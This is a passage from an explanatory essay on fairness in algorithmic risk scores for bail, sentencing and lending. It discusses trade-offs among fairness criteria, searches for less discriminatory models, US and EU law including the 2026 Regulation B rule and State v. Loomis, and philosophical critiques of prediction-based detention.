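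With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the safest way to equalize either pair of rates is to give each race its own threshold. They kept the total detained at 30% and estimated what each requirement would cost:

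| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would have released | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a county with 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 300. Under demographic parity, it would release 51 of them and detain 51 lower-risk people instead. The 9% is a relative increase, so if 80 of the people released under a single threshold were later arrested for a violent crime, parity would raise that number to about 87.

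The estimates depend on holding detention at 30%. A county could avoid the extra crime by detaining more people, though that would harm those additional people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest gathering better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community, which would make a mistaken flag less harmful. These options would not equalize the rates, but they could reduce the number of people a court jails needlessly.

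### Are the costs overstated?

Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that such estimates wrongly count arrests instead of offenses. If bias in the arrest data inflates Black defendants' risk scores, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict offending just as well or better. A fairness constraint that removes no more than this bias would then not reduce public safety.

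This reasoning holds only if police are sufficiently more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders. Suppose parity leads a court to release a Black defendant with a 27% chance of arrest and detain a white defendant with a 20% chance. Measured by arrests, the exchange makes the public less safe. But if police arrest 60% of Black offenders and 40% of white offenders, the two defendants' chances of offending are 45% and 50%, and the exchange makes the public safer. The exchange leaves public safety unchanged when police are 35% more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one, since 27 is 35% more than 20.

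For drug offenses, a difference that large is plausible. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of illegal drug users. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted violent arrests, partly to reduce this problem. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, police arrested a smaller share of Black violent offenders than of white ones. At the arrest rates for aggravated assault, the two defendants' chances of offending would be about 61% and 32%, so counting arrests would understate the cost. The objection is much stronger against a tool that predicts any arrest than against the 2017 estimates.

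Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own experiment does not settle the matter. They trained a standard model on the COMPAS data and then adjusted it to satisfy demographic parity. Its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. This seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, because the file they used for training does not record who was arrested again. A second file does, and it gives these results for 621 Black defendants and 623 others:

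| | Black: before | Black: after | Others: before | Others: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Not flagged but arrested again | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model came close to parity by flagging hardly anyone. Of the 277 people it no longer flagged, 87 had no new arrest. A court that detained everyone flagged would no longer detain those 87 needlessly. The other 190 were arrested again, and 143 of them were Black. Even if a fifth of those 143 had done nothing wrong, about 114 would have reoffended.

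These offenses are harmful even if policing is uneven. If police miss more white offenders, a court concerned only with safety would flag more white defendants to correct for this. There may be good reasons to detain far fewer people, but this experiment mixes that choice with the choice of a fairness criterion, whereas the 2017 study kept the two separate.

The complaint about yardsticks applies more strongly to an earlier mortgage study that the article summarizes. A fairness adjustment raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals for other applicants rose by 6%. A false positive here is an approval of someone whom lenders had refused, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. Some of those applicants would have repaid, so the increase does not show how much money a lender would lose.

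### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Reducing some gaps may barely lower accuracy, because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes and not who suffers them. Suppose 640 applicants in group A and 160 in group B would repay a loan, and two models approve the same number of bad loans. The first wrongly refuses 40 people in each group, or 6% of those in group A and 25% of those in group B. The second wrongly refuses 60 people in group A and 20 in group B, or 9% and 13%. Both models make 80 wrongful refusals, so they are equally accurate, but the gap between the groups is 19 percentage points under the first and about 3 under the second.

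Developers create such differences whenever they choose inputs, settings or a sample of past cases, and even when they start training from different random numbers. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that an algorithm with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

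This can be true even though Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that only one rule is best for public safety, because their proof takes the best possible estimate of each person's risk as given. Developers have limited data, and many of their models may fall short of that ideal by about the same amount. Small departures from the best rule also do little harm to public safety. If a court's threshold is 30%, releasing someone with a 31% risk and detaining someone with a 29% risk adds 0.02 expected crimes. Doing the same with people whose risks are 45% and 15% adds 0.30. The first reductions in a gap can therefore add very little crime, even when closing it would add a lot.

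Whether a search succeeds also depends on what counts as an alternative. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that institutions often accept a model whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the original's, or within the original's margin of statistical error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The second model above would fail because it makes more mistakes in group A. The paper also provides a statistical test that starts by assuming no alternative exists, so with little data it could miss one that does.

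In lending, some companies that Black and colleagues studied build thousands of candidate models and choose among them. A lender that searches this way and finds nothing better may have missed a model. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a more systematic search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Among linear models whose error rates stay within limits set by the lender's business needs, their method looks for the one with the smallest gap. It either finds a better model or certifies that no better linear model exists within those limits, though a model of another type or with new inputs could still be better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes their work as a step from a legal requirement to a technical procedure.

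Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine the limits of such searches in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. A model that looks fairer on past applicants may not be fairer for new ones, so a purely numerical definition of "less discriminatory" can mislead if nobody tests the model on fresh data. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 3.5 points, purely by chance. Real models make overlapping errors, which reduces the problem, but a lender should still measure the chosen model's gap on applicants it did not use in the search.

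Finding the best alternative can also take too much computation to be practical. Laufer and colleagues consider these limits weak, because simpler searches can still find useful improvements. They argue that the law should expect a reasonable search rather than a perfect one.

### When a loan does harm

Fairness criteria count who gets a loan, not what happens to them afterward. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a simple model in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

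change in score = p × gain from repaying − (1 − p) × loss from defaulting

If the gain is 50 points and the loss is 150, a loan helps, on average, people whose chance of repaying is above 75%. The bank in the earlier example needs 82%, because it risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. So on average, a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying helps the borrower but loses the bank money, while a loan to someone with a 40% chance hurts both.

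For the 600 people in group B, the average change in score depends on how many get loans:

| Share approved | Who gets a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | High scores | +10 |
| 58% | High and medium scores | +12.5 |
| 76% | Also 107 people with low scores | About 0 |
| 90% | Also 190 people with low scores | −10 |

If the bank had to give groups A and B equal opportunity, it would approve 58% of group B, and group B would benefit. But suppose demographic parity required the bank to approve group B at the same rate as a group of 10,000, where it approves 90%. Lowering the rate in the larger group would cost the bank more than making bad loans in group B, so it would approve 90% of group B too. The rule meant to help group B would then lower its average score by 10 points, whereas the score would have risen by 10 if the bank had sought only profit.

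Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score, and that neither is always safer than the other. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. If the bank's standard is stricter than the borrowers' break-even point, maximizing profit never lowers the group's average score, though it may deny loans to many people who would benefit.

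The case for parity rules is stronger when scores are biased. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, it lends that group too little, and a rule that forces it to lend more is more likely to help. Whether a parity rule does harm in lending therefore depends partly on how well the records reflect what people would actually do, as does the size of its drawbacks in court.

Liu and colleagues propose targeting borrowers' outcomes directly instead. The bank would decide how much profit to give up, then choose the threshold that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score. In the example, a bank willing to give up $3,000 would approve 58% of group B. The bank would need a good estimate of how a loan affects borrowers, which is harder to get than a repayment record.

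The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. In practice, repeated refusals can keep someone with little credit history from building more, so the model may understate the harm of lending too little. A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare. One borrower who defaults on a car loan may have kept a job for a year because of the car, while another may have lost savings in addition to having a lower score.

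## What does the law demand of these scores?

American law forbids lenders to use race or sex in a credit decision and requires them to explain refusals. A neutral formula with unequal results may also be unlawful, but since July 2026 that has depended largely on the kind of loan and the state. Courts face fewer rules. Wisconsin judges may consider a score from a secret formula as long as the score comes with written warnings. European law gives people rights against both lenders and the companies that score them, but none of these laws requires equal error rates across groups.

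### Treatment and impact

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A lender does this if it gives white applicants extra points or chooses a neutral-looking input to shut out Black applicants. Under disparate impact, a practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate.

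The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employment case the Supreme Court decided in 1971. A power company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The company lost, even though the Court did not find that it had intended to discriminate.

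Until 2026 the federal credit regulation, Regulation B, applied the same idea to lending in three steps:

1. A borrower or regulator shows that a practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The practice is still unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need as well in a way that has less unequal effects.

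The regulation's example was a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep the requirement if it could show that income was related to creditworthiness.

Ruth, the invented car loan applicant, would have had a strong claim under this test, because her bank could have made more money by looking at payment histories instead of neighborhoods. She would not have needed to prove why the bank used neighborhoods. If the bank had used payment histories, it would still have refused 40% of applicants in mostly Black Southside and 10% in mostly white Northside. That gap would probably have been lawful, because disparate impact law allows gaps that lenders can justify.

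Two federal statutes matter most. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans that pay for a home or use one as collateral. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit of every kind, including car loans, credit cards and business loans. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too.

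### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. One method the official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely qualified. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history, 10 for length of credit history and 5 for existing debt, while people who barely qualified average 25, 30 and 10. The largest shortfall is 20 points, so the lender would list a short credit history first.

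This is harder with a more flexible model, in which the effect of one fact depends on the others. The lender then has to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons.

The duty helps people find mistakes. A prisoner such as Glenn Rodríguez, who could not show that an error in his COMPAS assessment had affected his score, might have benefited from something similar. But it reveals little about discrimination, because a list of reasons does not show how often the same reasons exclude other people. The duty survived the changes of 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, is an advocacy group that opposes those changes.)

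### The credit rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed disparate impact from the regulation. Since July 21, Regulation B has included a statement that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The Bureau also deleted a warning that lenders could face challenges under this test over neutral factors in their credit scoring systems. A neutral factor is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favor or disadvantage a protected group.

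The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it stopped for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs. In an April 2025 executive order, the president had directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

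The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the law. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute in *Griggs* forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act says only that a creditor may not "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Bureau reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination.

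In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, had relied on congressional reports instead. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau considers such reports too weak to outweigh the text.

Critics say the text supports them. NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote the Act. Other commenters on the proposal noted that the Act requires courts to consider how intentional a violation was when setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation was intentional. The Bureau replies that this provision may refer to different degrees of intent.

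The critics have a better argument from the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. It also forbids lenders to "discriminate" without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court said it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless without such claims, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. The difference is real, but the CFPB admits in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed that part of the Act.

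Courts have not settled the question either. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims, and two others have assumed that it does without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two rulings on other grounds. A 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. A court could therefore still allow Ruth's claim under the Act, even though the regulation no longer supports it.

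The Bureau's policy concerns include a fear that lenders will consider race when designing their policies to avoid liability, and that this raises constitutional problems. It adds that disparate impact rules could burden AI developers and slow the use of models that expand credit. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race, and that lending to one borrower does not take a loan away from another.

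They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. This objection is serious because a developer can produce a large and needless gap just by choosing poor inputs. The Bureau accepts that neutral policies with unequal effects will no longer violate the Act, but says this was Congress's choice.

### Lawsuits and state law

In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the rule. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the public had only 32 days to comment. On October 29, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organizations filed a second suit in that state (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC's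 lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the second case, so its account of the rule comes from one side of the dispute.

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but an agency cannot undo the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. Other borrowers depend mainly on state law, which varies. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

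Massachusetts had already reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, in July 2025 over its AI underwriting. The state claimed that the company had failed to reduce the risk of unequal harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

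*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes one disputed input, the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former borrowers who default on their student loans. Using this rate resembles scoring Ruth by her neighborhood, because a reliable graduate gets a worse score when others from the same college fail to repay. The state also objected to "knockout rules", which reject an application automatically. One rule rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card.

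According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the settlement is an agreement that replaces a court order and requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for governing its models. It is not a court ruling that the model was unlawful. It does show that a state can impose testing duties without federal help, but only on lenders that do business there.

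New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed regulation on disparate impact that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it the following September. Romero (2026) describes the lenders' complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The lenders say that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant, while the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. In their view, the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids.

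### How lenders test their models

Lenders' practices depend on more than the wording of the law. Black and colleagues conducted 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and found that every lender in their study had a fair lending team. These teams usually begin by sorting models by risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get the deepest review, while those further from the customer may get only a light check.

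For the riskiest models, testers compare results across groups, for example by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. One lender instead treats a model as low risk if the gap between groups in predicted default is no larger than the gap in past defaults. This test is close to base rate tracking, the criterion Eva defends, and has the same weakness.

To compare groups, testers need to know applicants' race. Mortgage applicants can report theirs, but for other loans, lenders usually have to estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), bases the estimate on the applicant's surname and address. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The odds of 40 to 60 become 120 to 60, so the estimated chance that the applicant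 is Black is 67%.

Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but useful for measuring average gaps. They became standard after the Bureau described the method in a white paper. Lenders have no equally accepted method for traits such as disability. One engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Many lenders keep this information from the people who build their models. The builders form the "first line", and a separate "second line" tests for bias. In some firms the builders cannot see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong. Another firm gives builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times with small changes might work out applicants' race.

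When testers find a gap, most firms look for an alternative by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. Several participants considered this outdated for complex models, in which other inputs can easily replace the one removed. Firms disagree about how much accuracy they should give up, and some accept no loss. One participant recalled modelers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful.

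Executives make the final choice and can keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some teams therefore spend much of their time writing justifications for a gap instead of reducing it. One lender often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because its staff did not know what they would change.

Even so, participants said that most of this work would not happen without regulation. Inspections mattered more than lawsuits. Under employment law, the federal regulator mostly waits for complaints, but a refused borrower rarely knows how a model treated other people. Bank examiners can visit regularly and ask for test results without waiting for a complaint. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the firm documented its search for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant exam than out of fear of being sued.

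The interviews took place before the 2026 rule and did not include small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have made their firms sound better than they are. But if firms tested mainly because of inspections, the rule could weaken testing even where disparate impact lawsuits are still possible. Before it changed the regulation, the Bureau had already said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. Lawsuits and occasional settlements like Earnest's may not replace regular inspections.

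### Why lenders avoid using race to close a gap

A lender that wants to reduce a racial gap has to measure it, which means using information about race. Disparate treatment law makes many lenders nervous about going any further. How nervous they are depends on when they would use the information:

- **In the decision:** A bank could set a lower cut-off for Black applicants, as some of the repairs in the previous section require. This treats two people with the same file differently because of race, so it is the riskiest legally.
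- **In training:** A developer could penalize a model for racial gaps while it learns, then leave race out when the model scores applicants. Two people with the same file get the same score, but race has influenced what each fact is worth. Many lenders avoid this too.
- **In choosing a model:** A lender could build many models without race and pick one with a small gap. Several participants said their firms were comfortable with this.

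One source of the worry is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed. An employer could take such a step only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

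The comparison with lending is imperfect because the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, while a lender that picks a fairer model before using it takes nothing away from an identifiable person. Black and colleagues argue that the law does not rule out the newer methods. But a compliance officer has little to gain from testing that argument in court, and regulators never fully approved those methods.

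The Bureau fears that disparate impact liability makes lenders balance their decisions by race. According to these interviews, firms instead kept race away from the people building models, even when this made gaps harder to fix. The Bureau could answer that choosing a model for its smaller racial gap is itself a decision based on race. But a lender that does this still applies one formula to everybody, rather than setting a separate cut-off for each group.

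The 2026 rule gives lenders less reason to narrow unintended gaps. A car lender that uses race to narrow a gap can still face a disparate treatment claim, but the Bureau will no longer penalize it for leaving an unintended gap alone. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to test their models, but the Bureau declined to add this to the regulation.

### Secret formulas at sentencing

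Courts have no equivalent of a fair lending exam, so challenges to risk scores usually come from individual defendants. The best known is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

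Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy because the formula was a trade secret. The score was based on how groups of people had behaved, although he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it said that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and public records behind them. Such a check can reveal a wrong entry but not a badly chosen weight. On group data, the court agreed that the score described people like Loomis rather than Loomis himself, but reasoned that a judge would combine it with other information. On sex, it accepted that scoring men and women separately made the tool more accurate. A lender could not use that defense, because credit law forbids using sex even where it improves accuracy.

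The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in a sentence. It may help a judge choose low-risk people for alternatives to prison, or set conditions of supervision. Reports to the judge must also carry written warnings:

- The company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores are based on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
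- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate, but they don't specify how far a judge should discount a score. The limits are also hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and a higher court can rarely prove otherwise. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a problem in the case. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

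Legislatures can demand more, as Idaho did in 2019. Its law requires pretrial risk tools to be open to inspection and bars their makers from citing trade secrecy to withhold information from a defendant.

### A federal tool that must face review

Federal law requires the government to check the fairness of the risk tool used in federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 lets many prisoners earn 10 to 15 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programs or activities. They can use the credit to move earlier to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement, but generally only if their risk level is minimum or low. The Justice Department built the tool, called PATTERN, to set that level. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

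The Act requires an annual review that compares reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners" from different demographic groups. This amounts to choosing a family of fairness criteria, which is rare in American law. Under these criteria, people with the same rating should reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. Flores and colleagues applied the same kind of test to COMPAS. The Act does not require equal error rates.

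The review of PATTERN published in December 2021 found that it overpredicted general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underpredicted violent reoffending for some prisoners of color. For example, if 40% of white prisoners with a certain score reoffend but only 35% of Black prisoners with that score do, the tool overpredicts for Black prisoners. A Black prisoner could then miss the cut-off for early release because his score overstates his group's risk. NPR reported in January 2022 that mistakes had also left about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category.

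The department changed the cut-offs later that year and expected more Black and Hispanic prisoners to qualify. The change could help many of them, but moving a cut-off for everyone does not make the same score correspond to the same risk in each group. To do that, developers would have to change the inputs or weights, or score the groups differently, which would raise the constitutional problem of using race. The reviews also count arrests, so they are open to label bias. Still, the public knows about PATTERN's errors because Congress required the reviews.

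### Europe: the score as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company explained its method only in general terms and called the rest a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

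The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's decision counted, people would have no effective way to challenge the calculation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had made it. The ruling applies to the company that makes the score, whereas American fair lending law covers lenders but not the vendors of credit scores, as Black and colleagues note.

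The ruling does not ban credit scores. Automated decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Much depends on what "draws strongly" means. A lender could have an employee approve each refusal, but if the employee almost never disagrees with the score, the score probably still counts as the decision.

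In February 2025 the Court added, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the two sides' interests, a procedure Loomis did not have.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the systems themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A tool that flagged people as future criminals from their address and family background alone would be illegal. One that helped an official assess someone convicted of robbery would more likely count as "high-risk", which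 is lawful but regulated.

Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Many lenders will have to assess the effects on people's rights before they use such a system. The Act as passed also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do and strict safeguards apply. This addresses a problem American lenders have had to handle with firewalls and guesses. But the Act does not specify which fairness criterion a score should meet or how large a gap is acceptable. There is also disagreement about whether its definition of AI covers a traditional scorecard.

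The high-risk duties were due to start for lenders in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, European borrowers who want to challenge a credit score will rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

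## Should these decisions rest on prediction at all?

Courts could rely on prediction much less than they do. A judge can punish people for what they have done, and a court can prevent some missed hearings by reminding defendants to attend. Lenders have less choice, because they need some idea of whether a borrower will repay. The strongest objections to prediction therefore concern jail, and they would still apply if scores were accurate and had equal error rates for every group. They are a weaker argument for going back to judges who decide without scores, because those judges also predict.

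### Judged by other people's records

Leon, the invented 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, is in jail because he scored 60%. That score comes from other people's records, and Leon would have stayed out of trouble. Many people think a court owes him a decision based on his own conduct. Eric Loomis made a similar argument to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which rejected it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this complaint to older debates about racial profiling, stereotyping and statistical evidence in trials. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a building took part in a riot, and there is no evidence about which five did not. A randomly chosen person from the building is 95% likely to be guilty, but few people would accept a conviction on that basis.

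Witnesses or video at a trial might show who rioted, but bail depends on what Leon will do next month, and the only evidence of that is what he and other people have done before. A judge who releases him because he has a steady job is also generalizing from how people with jobs usually behave.

Philosophers have suggested several compromises. Some would rule out only certain generalizations, such as those about race. Others would add more facts about the person, although even then the estimate would be based on other people. According to the Encyclopedia, Eidelson accepts statistics about groups as long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's choices set them apart. On this view, if Leon has just entered drug treatment, the judge should consider that even if it isn't part of the score.

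Grant describes a related problem called "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a prosperous area. A poor person who would obey the law or repay a loan therefore has trouble showing it. Ruth, the invented car loan applicant, had a good payment history, but an equally reliable person with a thin credit file has nothing similar to show a bank.

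### What the state owes any defendant

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found the same error rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County. Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from what the state owes every defendant. American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Complaints about being treated worse than other people mostly fall under the equal protection clause, and complaints about treatment that no one should receive fall under due process.

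A court could equalize false positive rates by needlessly jailing more people from the group with the lower rate. This would remove the inequality, but every harmless person in jail would still have reason to object to being held.

Some critics call pretrial detention based on risk "precrime", because the state locks people up to prevent future crimes instead of punishing past ones. They object that this fails to respect defendants as responsible people who can still choose to obey the law. Narayanan considers this debate important but does not take a side.

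One approach is to ask how dangerous someone must be before jailing them does more good than harm. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime can justify it. In their view, no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

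If people regard a month in jail as half as bad as a serious assault (an invented figure), jailing someone for a month does more good than harm only if it has at least a 50% chance of preventing such an assault. In the data used to build the PSA, 11.1% of people at the highest of the six original levels of violence risk were arrested for a violent offense while on release. Some violence doesn't lead to an arrest, but even twice that rate would be far below 50%.

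Survey answers about hypothetical choices are a weak basis for policy, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results. The argument also depends on prediction, since it uses risk estimates to show that few defendants are dangerous enough to detain. It supports a much higher threshold for detention, which a score could help a court apply.

### A perfect score in an unequal society

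Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfect risk score could reproduce injustice. For the two invented groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, a score that predicted every outcome correctly would satisfy calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds. A court that detained everyone the score flagged would still jail 500 of every 1,000 people in the first group and 300 of every 1,000 in the second.

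Green argues that past and present discrimination has created conditions that raise crime in Black communities. If so, jailing people in proportion to their risk would punish those communities for disadvantages society imposed on them, while appearing fair. This objection would apply even if arrest data were unbiased.

What Green calls formal algorithmic fairness examines a single decision in isolation. Substantive algorithmic fairness also considers why groups differ in risk and what happens to people with high scores. It leads to two kinds of reform:

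- **Reducing the gap in risk before people reach court.** Green cites evidence that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime.
- **Making a high score less harmful.** A court could detain fewer people, or respond to risk with practical support. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, with no observed increase in reoffending.

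If the court in the example detained only a tenth of the people it flagged, the detention rates would be 5% and 3%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2, although people in the first group would still be 1.7 times as likely to be detained.

Even with these reforms, an imperfect score cannot meet every fairness criterion when base rates differ, but it matters less which one it fails. The reforms also take effect at very different speeds. Better schools cannot help a judge deciding Leon's case this afternoon, but a court could narrow its grounds for detention fairly quickly.

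Green's 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism* develops the approach into a method for data scientists. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green recalls working on a model for the city of Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. Better predictions would not have helped, because the city could not afford to repair or demolish the properties and the team's web platform stopped working soon after the handover.

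### Prediction or help?

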